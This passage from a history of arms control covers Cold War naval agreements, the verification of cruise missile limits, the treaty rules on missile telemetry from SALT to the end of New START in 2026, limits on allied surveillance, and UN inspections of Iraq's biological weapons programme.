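From the mid-1970s, most newer Soviet missile submarines patrolled in defended home waters. Missiles fired from there would give the United States much more warning than missiles fired from near its coast, so if the Soviet Union had chosen these patrol areas to reassure the United States, the choice would count as one of the larger acts of restraint of the Cold War.

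The evidence suggests that Soviet missile submarines stayed closer to home because longer-range missiles had made distant patrols unnecessary and stolen American messages had revealed how dangerous those patrols were. Tritten adds that Soviet leaders preferred to keep nuclear weapons nearby and under tight control. But they made no promise to keep the submarines there. Older Yankee submarines still patrolled off American coasts, and in 1985 the director of US naval intelligence told Congress that some Delta submarines had also deployed forward, which cut their missiles' flight time.

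The Soviet Navy did not give up its plans to hunt Western missile submarines either. Its leading writers had long described destroying them as a main wartime task, though Tritten notes that the navy's abilities fell well short of this. The retreat gave Americans more warning of an attack from most Soviet submarines, but the Soviet Union could end that benefit at any time.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

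The agreement that the American and Soviet navies signed on 25 May 1972 dealt with the more immediate danger of incidents between their ships and aircraft. In the 1960s their ships often cut across each other's bows or aimed guns at each other, and aircraft flew low over ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low near an American aircraft carrier.

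The United States proposed talks in 1968. Lacy observes that the US government seldom publicised its part in creating the agreement, which was hard to reconcile with its general opposition to naval arms control.

The rules concerned behaviour that both crews could see. Captains had to follow the international regulations for preventing collisions and keep well clear of the other side's formations. A ship watching another had to stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots could not practise attacks on them or perform aerobatics overhead. Each government had to give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger shipping or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended protection from simulated attacks to civilian ships. The two sides discussed fixed minimum distances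 but never agreed on any.

Naval officers passed complaints through the attachés at the two embassies and met once a year to review incidents. They brought photographs and logs. Because the meetings were private, neither side had to defend its captains in public. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the meeting but did not end the annual reviews.

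By American counts, dangerous encounters fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations could explain the drop in the early 1970s, but not why the number stayed low when relations worsened. Commanders on both sides also had their own reasons to avoid wrecking expensive ships. The agreement probably helped by giving them a common standard and a way to complain that did not involve politicians.

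The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement could not settle a disagreement about where ships had a right to be. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in the Black Sea. The American ships were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied. The two governments resolved the legal question in a separate statement the following year.

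The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement contained no rules for conduct between submerged submarines. Surface ships exercising with submarines had to signal that boats were below, but a submarine trailing another had no duty to keep its distance or make itself known. Either duty would have required it to reveal its position. Underwater collisions continued, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine came up beneath the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan.

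### Cruise missiles that fitted a torpedo tube

In the 1980s both navies deployed long-range nuclear cruise missiles small enough to launch from an ordinary torpedo tube. Satellites could still count submarines, but they could not show whether a tube held a nuclear missile, a conventional one, a torpedo or nothing. At the end of 1987 the two governments agreed to look for limits on these weapons outside the main treaty on strategic arms.

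The US Navy opposed limits and did not want inspectors on its ships. Edward Lacey defended this position in a magazine published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine force. He wrote that inspectors would have to search every Soviet submarine at the same moment to be sure how many missiles there were, and even then some might be ashore. The Soviet Union could also test a missile over a short distance to conceal its true range, or replace a conventional warhead with a nuclear one after the inspectors had left. Inspections would therefore provide only doubtful assurance, he argued, while exposing the most sensitive technology on American submarines to Soviet inspectors.

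Myers, an American naval lieutenant, reached a different conclusion in *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* (1989). Myers thought existing technology was good enough to verify a limit, and advised the Navy to argue that it needed the missiles instead of claiming that nobody could verify one. Myers examined methods including monitoring factory gates, tagging and sealing missiles, and detecting nuclear material. Several of these could have been used on land, before a missile reached a submarine.

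The two men disagreed partly about how much certainty a limit required. Lacey wanted to be sure that the Soviet Union had not hidden a single missile over the limit, while Myers asked only for adequate verification. Myers's standard was reasonable because a few extra cruise missiles would have added little to arsenals of more than 10,000 strategic warheads each. The risk to submarine secrets was a stronger objection, at least to any scheme that sent inspectors aboard.

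In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested whether a detector could find a warhead without anyone opening the missile. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged the experiment on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Americans placed a gamma-ray detector on a launch tube that held a nuclear cruise missile. The detector picked up radiation characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which are used in nuclear weapons. The scientists calculated that it could probably have identified these materials from four metres away, and that the measurement would not reveal the warhead's detailed design. Soviet scientists also detected the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter.

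The test weakened the claim that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one. But it was done on a surface ship whose owner had shown the visitors which tube to examine. An owner trying to cheat could have added shielding or kept the warhead elsewhere. The test also did not change the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons on any ship.

When the two presidents signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in July 1991, they dealt with long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea in separate declarations. Each government would state every year how many it planned to deploy over the following five years, and neither would exceed 880. The declarations were political commitments with no provision for inspection. The ceiling was well above what the United States had deployed, so it required no cuts.

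### The pledges of 1991

The ceiling hardly mattered two months later, because on 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Tactical weapons are those intended for use in battle rather than against distant cities or silos. The order covered nuclear cruise missiles, nuclear bombs on aircraft carriers and nuclear depth charges for land-based patrol aircraft. Missile submarines kept their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later. Both leaders said they would destroy some of the weapons and store the rest on land.

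These were parallel unilateral pledges, and some analysts had expected progress to come this way. In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (1989), the strategist Colin Gray wrote that real arms control happened mostly through each side's own decisions, whether or not the other reciprocated. Lacy thought the United States could reassure Moscow more easily without making binding written commitments.

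Bush acted quickly because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and he wanted Gorbachev to collect them while he still could. The US Navy also gave up less than it appeared to. Tactical nuclear weapons took up space, needed guards and special training, and made some countries reluctant to admit American ships to their ports. Conventional missiles had become accurate enough to replace them for many missions. The United States might eventually have withdrawn its weapons without a Soviet response. The Soviet Navy, which relied on nuclear weapons to offset American carriers, would have been less likely to remove its own that autumn if Bush had not gone first.

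The two sides exchanged no inventories and allowed no inspectors aboard, so each relied on the other's word and its own intelligence services. The United States announced in July 1992 that it had finished its withdrawal. That same month, Stein and colleagues noted that Gorbachev had given no timetable and that they did not know where the Black Sea Fleet's nuclear weapons were. Russia reported in 1993 that its naval weapons were ashore.

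The withdrawal seems to have lasted for many years. Regehr (2018), in *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*, writes that American and Russian attack submarines had not carried tactical nuclear weapons since the pledges, though he calls the absence of nuclear cruise missiles on them an assumption. But the State Department has accused Russia of not fully keeping its 1991 and 1992 commitments, and the Pentagon believes that Russia still has nuclear weapons for its ships and submarines. Outsiders cannot confirm either view, because the same type of missile may carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

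The United States retired its last nuclear cruise missiles for submarines in the early 2010s. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed a new one, citing Russia's large stock of tactical weapons. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but in 2023 Congress ordered the government to have it ready by 2034. Putting it to sea would not break a treaty, and in 1991 Bush had promised only that American ships would not carry such weapons "under normal circumstances".

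## Signals intelligence as a tool and as a target of agreements, 1972 to 2026

A satellite photograph can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how much weight each missile can carry or how many warheads it releases. During the Cold War, the United States learned much of this by intercepting radio signals from Soviet missiles on test flights. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules that protected this interception because their treaties depended on it. Attempts to limit spying itself have achieved much less.

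### What a test missile gives away

A missile seldom survives a test flight, so its designers fit it with instruments that radio their readings, called telemetry, to the ground. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a test missile usually sent 40 to 60 channels of measurements such as fuel pressure and acceleration. A foreign listening post within range could also record them.

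Brandwein, in *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret CIA article of 1964, explained how to make sense of such a recording. The eavesdropper had two handicaps. The curve of the Earth hid the missile until it had climbed above the listener's horizon, and only the designers knew what each channel measured and on what scale. Analysts therefore began by looking for measurements that every flight needs. The most useful was acceleration. A missile gets lighter as it burns fuel, so if the thrust is constant, its acceleration rises along a predictable curve:

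a = F / (m − qt)

Here F is the thrust, m is the mass at ignition, q is the mass of propellant burned each second and t is the time since ignition. The ratio m/q is the time the stage would need to burn its entire mass. No real missile does this, but analysts could extend the acceleration curve to that time, when the acceleration would become infinite.

In Brandwein's example, a second stage ignites 105 seconds after launch and shuts down at 250 seconds, and the extended acceleration curve reaches infinity at 308 seconds. The stage burned propellant for 145 seconds and would have needed another 58 to burn away all the remaining mass. The payload and empty stage together weighed 58/145, or 40%, as much as the propellant, so the payload alone could weigh no more than that. Analysts could calculate this limit without knowing any of the weights.

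Analysts needed the missile's size to convert such ratios into tonnes. Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration. The long pipe from the upper tank to the engine vibrates like an organ pipe, so analysts could work out its length from its pitch, and the lower tank is roughly as long as the pipe. If the level fell twice as fast in one tank as in the other, the engine was more likely to be using nitric acid than liquid oxygen.

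Telemetry could also show whether a missile officially outside a treaty's limits had the capability to fall within them. The 1972 limits did not cover the Soviet SS-20, officially an intermediate-range missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports that American analysts decoded its telemetry and came to believe that the Soviet Union had tested it with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel would have given the missile intercontinental range.

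### A promise not to hide

In the Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment. The text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so the Soviet Union could keep assembling submarines under a roof.

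This non-concealment rule was unusual because two rivals had agreed not to obstruct some of each other's spying. They did not say which sensors the rule protected. Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, a history published by the NSA, suggests the vagueness was probably intentional. It let the United States protect its satellites, whose existence it did not officially admit until 1978. It also let Washington avoid discussing its listening posts, such as the one on Shemya Island in Alaska that recorded Soviet missiles coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula.

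The rule worked fairly well for buildings. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was digging about 150 silos of a new design, although the agreement banned new launchers. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch control centres. The two sides discussed this in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private body set up for such complaints, and in early 1977 Washington accepted the explanation. Even the Heritage Foundation, a strong critic of Soviet compliance, thought it implausible that Moscow would try to install 150 illegal missiles where satellites were bound to see them.

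Telemetry was harder to deal with. The 1972 agreement did not mention it, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was encoding some telemetry channels.

### Channels that Washington would not name

The second agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, made telemetry more important. It allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), published by the American Presidency Project, defined a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) differed by more than 5% from those of existing types. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each type, at ten for the largest Soviet missile. Telemetry helped in checking these limits because a satellite could not weigh a missile or watch it release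 its warheads in flight.

The obvious solution, a list of channels that neither side could encrypt, would have exposed American intelligence capabilities. Asking for the channel that reported fuel levels, for example, would have revealed that the United States could receive it, had worked out what it measured and had no better source. Soviet engineers could then have encrypted everything else. The subject was so sensitive that for several years American negotiators had orders not to mention telemetry, even while they pressed for limits on concealment. A Soviet negotiator eventually brought it up.

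Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, wanted a ban on encoding missile data. According to a press report in the CIA's files, he warned the White House that without a ban he would have to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. Another press report from the time, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, says that some officials thought he exaggerated the importance of the data.

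Accounts differ on whether the United States asked for a complete ban on encrypting telemetry. Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Americans wanted no encryption at all. The Washington Post reported that they never proposed a complete ban, mainly because negotiators were sure Moscow would refuse. The final text let each side encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

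Rowny called the treaty's rule on encrypting telemetry a "Catch 22". He argued that the Soviet Union would leave unencrypted only what the treaty's provisions covered, and would keep what Washington wanted to measure out of those provisions. He overstated the problem, since the treaty limited throw-weight and warhead numbers, which telemetry helped to measure. But the rule left each side to decide for itself how much encryption was allowed.

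Secretary of State Cyrus Vance tried to make the rule more definite by citing a July 1978 missile test whose telemetry the Soviet Union had heavily encrypted. That December he told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that doing the same under the treaty would impede verification. Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. Vance avoided saying which telemetry channels mattered by citing the whole flight.

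Gromyko's silence was weak evidence of agreement. That same month, while Vance was holding talks on the treaty, the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of its heaviest missile, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report in the CIA's files. The United States also had fewer ways to make up for lost data after early 1979, when the revolution in Iran deprived it of two listening posts near the main Soviet launch site.

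### Disputes over Soviet encryption

Soviet encryption rose sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, thought the Soviets were reacting to the US decision to leave the treaty unratified and only avoid undercutting it as long as the Soviet Union did the same. In a January 1984 letter to Congress, President Reagan said that the encryption violated SALT II (Reagan Library, 1984). Soviet officials said that they encrypted only what the treaty allowed.

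The sharpest dispute concerned the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile. Moscow had already declared another missile as its one permitted new type, so it described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. The United States calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. He did not publish figures that would have settled the dispute, and American officials said that encryption was heaviest on SS-25 tests.

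The two American complaints were in tension. If the United States could measure throw-weight well enough to accuse Moscow of building a banned missile, the encryption had not hidden everything, though it could still have made the estimate less certain, which was enough to "impede" verification. According to an American report quoted in another press article in the CIA's files, no other source of the data was normally available for three new Soviet missiles, including the SS-25. Moscow asked which data Washington was missing, but Washington would not answer, for the same reason it had not named the channels in the 1970s.

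Officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations conceded that deciding when encryption broke the rule was a "judgment call". In May 1986 Reagan cited the SS-25 and the encryption when he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II.

Later evidence favoured the American side on the missile. Soviet data for the 1991 strategic arms treaty gave the SS-25 a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and the SS-13 one of 600. The two treaties did not measure throw-weight in exactly the same way, but the gap is far larger than 5%.

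### Exchanging the recordings

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, replaced the judgement call with a much simpler rule. A side testing a missile had to broadcast its telemetry and, with limited exceptions, could not encrypt it. After the test, it had to give the other side magnetic tapes of everything the missile had transmitted and the information needed to interpret them.

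The tapes removed both handicaps that Brandwein had described, since they covered parts of the flight that foreign listeners could not hear and came with a key to the channels. They also solved the problem that the SALT II negotiators could not. Because each side received everything, it never had to say what it needed or what it had intercepted. Each side could also check the tapes for tampering by comparing them with its own recordings, without revealing that those recordings existed.

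The exchange did require disclosure, but mainly of information about missiles. The methods of interception, which depended on concealment, stayed secret.

Arguments did not stop entirely. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had failed to hand over all the required material for some tests. That dispute was narrower than the one over SALT II because both sides could establish whether a tape had arrived. The tapes were not the only reason for the decline in arguments. Relations had improved enormously by the time START came into force in 1994, and inspectors could check many of the limits in person.

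New START, signed in 2010, kept the exchange of missile telemetry but reduced it to no more than five launches a year on each side. Each side chose which of its own launches to share. Telemetry was no longer essential for verification because the treaty limited deployed warheads and launchers, which inspectors could count, and did not limit throw-weight. Russia was also testing more new missiles than the United States, so it would have revealed more by sharing telemetry.

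| Agreement | Rule on hiding telemetry | What the testing side handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | General ban on deliberate concealment; no mention of telemetry | Nothing |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Encryption allowed unless it impeded verification | Nothing |
| START, 1991 | Encryption banned, with limited exceptions | Tapes of test flights and the means to interpret them |
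| New START, 2010 | No general ban on encryption | Recordings of up to five launches a year |

### The end of New START

Before the 2020 pandemic, the United States and Russia made 18 inspection visits a year under New START, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits stopped that spring and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though Vladimir Putin promised to stay within the limits on weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Biden administration also kept to the limits but took countermeasures. From June 2023 these included withholding telemetry from American launches.

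For its last three years, New START was largely closed to verification. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors had been able to check this by choosing a missile and asking to see its covered front end.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer made no provision for verification. President Trump called the offer a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and its ban on interfering with national technical means lapsed with it.

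Since New START expired, the only limit has been a unilateral Russian pledge. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Moscow would respect the old ceilings as long as the United States did. The United States made no matching promise. It wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it wanted to address China's growing arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if both began.

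By late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Xi Jinping left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any negotiations.

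### Understandings among allies

The missile treaties protected some interception but did not forbid any. The closest thing to a limit is an understanding among the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, often called the Five Eyes, that they will not target each other's citizens. This expectation developed over time from a March 1946 agreement between American and British intelligence authorities to share most of what they learned from foreign communications. They defined "foreign" to exclude the United States and the British Commonwealth.

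The understanding has an escape clause. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a 2005 draft directive to journalists, and the Guardian published it. Under the draft, the NSA could target citizens of partner countries without their governments' knowledge if this served American interests. President Obama said in February 2014 that the United States had no "no-spy agreement" with any country, including Britain.

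The Five Eyes governments have good reasons not to spy on one another. Because they share listening stations, staff and methods, each would lose a great deal if a partner caught it cheating, and each is more likely than most governments to catch the others. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the deal creates a large surplus and the partners are unusually transparent to one another. They reached this position by disclosing hidden capabilities to one another over decades, which rivals would not do.

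Germany sought something similar and failed to get it. In August 2013 Ronald Pofalla, who ran Chancellor Angela Merkel's office, announced that the United States had offered a no-spy agreement. That October, reports that the NSA had targeted Merkel's mobile phone made an agreement far more urgent for the German government. By early 2014 the talks had stalled. Emails that German media published in 2015 suggest that the White House had never promised such a deal, and that Pofalla had presented the American position too favourably before a federal election.

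American officials feared that other allies would want the same terms as Germany. Germany could also offer less in return than the Five Eyes partners, and neither side could have checked that the other had stopped spying. Germany's position looked even weaker when it emerged that its foreign intelligence service had itself spied on friendly governments and had searched its intercepts for European targets that the NSA had supplied. In July 2014 Germany expelled the senior CIA officer in Berlin after discovering an American informant in its intelligence service.

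### American limits on American surveillance

Obama offered a unilateral pledge instead of a treaty. In January 2014 he said that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling national security purpose. He did not publish a list of those leaders. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, was protected but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was not, and that the NSA could still listen to the advisers of protected leaders.

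On the same day, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which extended some privacy protections to foreigners. Agencies could use information collected in bulk for only six purposes, such as countering terrorism, espionage and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They could not collect intelligence to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage. Governments later tried to agree on a similar rule about commercial hacking. The directive restricted how agencies used information but left their methods of collecting it secret.

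The stronger pressure to limit American surveillance came from the EU's Court of Justice. American companies wanted to move Europeans' personal data to the United States, which European law allowed only if the data would be adequately protected there. The court struck down one arrangement for these transfers in 2015 and its successor in 2020, largely because of American surveillance. President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to one of 12 listed objectives, and it created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from people in approved countries. The president can add objectives, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

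This was an exchange of sorts. The European Commission approved a new data transfer arrangement in July 2023, which gave the United States a commercial reason to keep the order in force. But the arrangement restrained American agencies without placing matching limits on European ones.

In December 2022 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a non-binding declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. It affirms shared principles, including a legal basis for access, independent oversight and a means of redress. It covers data that governments use legal powers to obtain from companies, but not the covert interception that caused most of the anger in 2013.

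### What outsiders can check

The Data Protection Review Court does not tell foreigners who complain to it whether American agencies had been watching them. It replies that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which. Confirming that the agencies intercepted a message could reveal how they did it.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can require American companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024. The new rules limit the reasons for surveillance rather than its scale, so the rise does not show that agencies broke them, but the figures provide no evidence that the rules reduced surveillance. The government publishes no comparable count for overseas interception that does not need the companies' help.

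Declassified court opinions provide better evidence. They describe violations of Section 702's rules in some detail, including improper FBI searches for information about Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can read classified files, has also published long reports on the programme. Both sources depend on officials who had access that outsiders did not, so their value depends on those officials' independence.

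That independence weakened in 2025. In January the Trump administration removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for the board to take most formal decisions. In May a federal judge ruled that the administration had unlawfully removed the two members who sued, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had meanwhile challenged the data transfer arrangement in the EU's General Court. In September 2025 the court ruled against him and found that the Data Protection Review Court was sufficiently independent. The General Court judged the arrangement on the facts of July 2023, when the Commission approved it, so it did not take into account the later removals at the oversight board. Latombe appealed that October, and the question was still open going into 2026.

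### Why no treaty bans spying

Almost every country outlaws spying against itself, but no general treaty forbids governments to spy on each other in peacetime. The Hague Regulations of 1907 deal with spies caught in war. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects embassies and their correspondence and requires diplomats to obey local law, but it does not address most other forms of espionage. After Snowden's leaks, Brazil and Germany sponsored a United Nations resolution on digital privacy. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2013, asking states to review their surveillance but not binding them to stop any of it.

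Lawyers disagree about whether peacetime spying is legal when no treaty forbids it. Some argue that states may do whatever they have not agreed to forbid, while others argue that many operations already violate the target's sovereignty. Governments that discover a spy usually arrest or expel the person, and seldom demand a general rule that would also apply to their own intelligence services.

A ban on signals intelligence would be extremely hard to enforce. Intercepting a radio signal leaves no trace on it, so the victim may never know. The same antenna can serve civilian purposes, and inspectors who examined the recordings would learn which codes their own government needed to change. A ban would therefore probably not work, with or without inspections.

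Some scholars defend the lack of a ban on spying by arguing that spying makes other agreements possible. The missile treaties are their best evidence. The Soviet Union would not have admitted inspectors in 1972, and the United States would not have accepted a limit it could not check, so without satellites and listening posts there would probably have been no agreement. Spying contributed less directly to the much larger cuts that came later, because by then inspectors and exchanged data provided much of the verification. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that American and Soviet stockpiles once reached about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and puts each country's total at roughly 4,000 strategic warheads after the reductions.

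The argument does not justify every kind of spying. Reading another government's negotiating instructions, as the United States did in 1921, helps one side get a better bargain but does not help either side check compliance. It can also undo an agreement after it is signed. Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its cabinet offices in 2004 during negotiations over undersea oil and gas. It then challenged the resulting treaty, which the two countries replaced in 2018. In a related case, the International Court of Justice ordered Australia in March 2014 not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. International courts have rarely issued such orders, and this one applied only to a single dispute.

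Spying cannot verify compliance with every agreement, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The negotiators of 1972 and 1979 took a narrower and more useful approach, choosing limits that particular sensors could check and then protecting those sensors from interference. They did not have to decide whether the rest of espionage was acceptable.

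## Attempts to add inspection to the biological weapons ban, 1991 to 2026

In 1991 the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq with authority to go anywhere and examine anything. They needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological agents for war. Also in 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, set up a study of how they might check compliance. The negotiations that followed collapsed in 2001, and a new round was still under way in December 2026.

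### How inspectors found Iraq's programme

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for everything except the nuclear programme. Iraq admitted only to defensive biological research by ten people between 1985 and 1990.

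The most important site was Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made protein for animal feed. Inspectors disagreed about its purpose even after visiting it. According to a former official's account cited by CBW Events, the internal report of one 1994 inspection concluded that the site could not be used to produce biological weapons, which infuriated some members of the team.

UNSCOM had more success with bookkeeping. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in autumn 1994 it tried to account for the equipment and growth media (nutrients in which bacteria multiply) that Iraq had acquired, then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. Inspectors found 22 tonnes of growth media unused and could not trace another 20. Iraq said its hospitals had used the missing media to diagnose patients, but The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* explains that the types and amounts were wrong for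 that. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq told UNSCOM it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq also said Al Hakam had made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding all this, and inspectors collected a large cache of documents from his chicken farm.

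UNSCOM's chairman heard these admissions in Baghdad before he met Kamel. At first, therefore, the defection mattered because Iraq feared what Kamel might say. The inspectors had already established that Iraq had an offensive programme, but without the defection Iraq might have kept denying that it had built the weapons.

UNSCOM then had to monitor many sites with ordinary civilian uses. Its list of 79 biological sites included 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Only five were known to have played a significant part in the weapons programme. In about six months, inspectors made more than 150 visits, including over 20 to Al Hakam, which Iraq demolished under their supervision in 1996.

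### Why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors

Iraq continued to block inspections in the late 1990s, although by then it had little left to hide. It had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, along with many of the records that could have proved it had done so. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but that Saddam hoped to resume them once sanctions ended.

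Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the inspectors would help overthrow him. The United States was supporting his opponents, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Special Security Organization, which hid weapons work from inspectors, also protected Saddam personally. An inspector who interviewed its staff or mapped a presidential palace would learn how to find him. Saddam and his advisers discussed this danger in recorded meetings. Nearly every visit that Iraq obstructed involved a site that could reveal how to find him.

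*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on captured Iraqi records, gives more weight to the lack of any reward for cooperating. In 1991 Kamel persuaded Saddam to declare only what the inspectors already knew, because new admissions might bring new punishment. Iraq's admissions in 1995 did make Western governments more suspicious. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told advisers that he could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq announced it would stop cooperating.

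The two explanations are compatible. Saddam kept inspectors out of places where he feared their access would endanger him, and without a reward he would not take the risk of letting them in. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the security risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That assumes the United States would have rewarded compliance by lifting sanctions and leaving Saddam in power. After 1997 American officials said openly that they wanted him gone, so even safe inspections might not have produced a deal.

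Even so, the inspections achieved a lot. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that Iraq's banned programmes were mostly gone. But Iraq had accepted the inspectors after losing a war, as Germany had after 1918. UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, considered the inspectors' powers unlikely to serve as a model for other countries.

### Yearly declarations that nobody checks

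Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began with a much milder measure than inspection. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded the reporting forms. These reports, called confidence-building measures, now cover each country's high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, relevant laws and unusual outbreaks of disease. They also describe any offensive or defensive programmes the country has had since 1946.

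The declarations are politically but not legally binding, and many governments ignored them. In the early 2000s only about a quarter to a third of members sent one in a typical year, and the share reached about half in the early 2020s. A missing declaration may mean only that a small health ministry had nobody to fill it in, so a low return rate is weak evidence of cheating.

A government can also fill in the form dishonestly. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchanges while hiding its own programme, which Russia declared only in 1992, after Yeltsin admitted it had existed. No international staff check the forms against other evidence, and many governments let only other members read theirs. The exchange does give members a baseline, so a government that later finds an undeclared laboratory can ask why it was left off the form.

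### Twenty-one ways to check

In 1991 the members also asked government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts held four meetings in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and assessed 21 measures. Some, such as reading scientific publications, tracking exports and studying satellite images, could be done off-site. Others, including interviews, audits, sampling and continuous monitoring with instruments, required entry to a site.

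They found that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying. Satellites could show a building but not its purpose, and a sample could reveal an organism that the owner was allowed to keep. Combining measures was more promising. If a plant declared that it made vaccine, for example, inspectors could check that claim against its purchases, equipment, production records and staff's accounts. UNSCOM soon caught Iraq in much this way.

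A special conference in 1994 asked a new group to decide how much access governments would tolerate and how sure they needed to be, which the experts had not had to do. The group spent six years drafting a protocol, or supplementary treaty.

### What the draft protocol would have required

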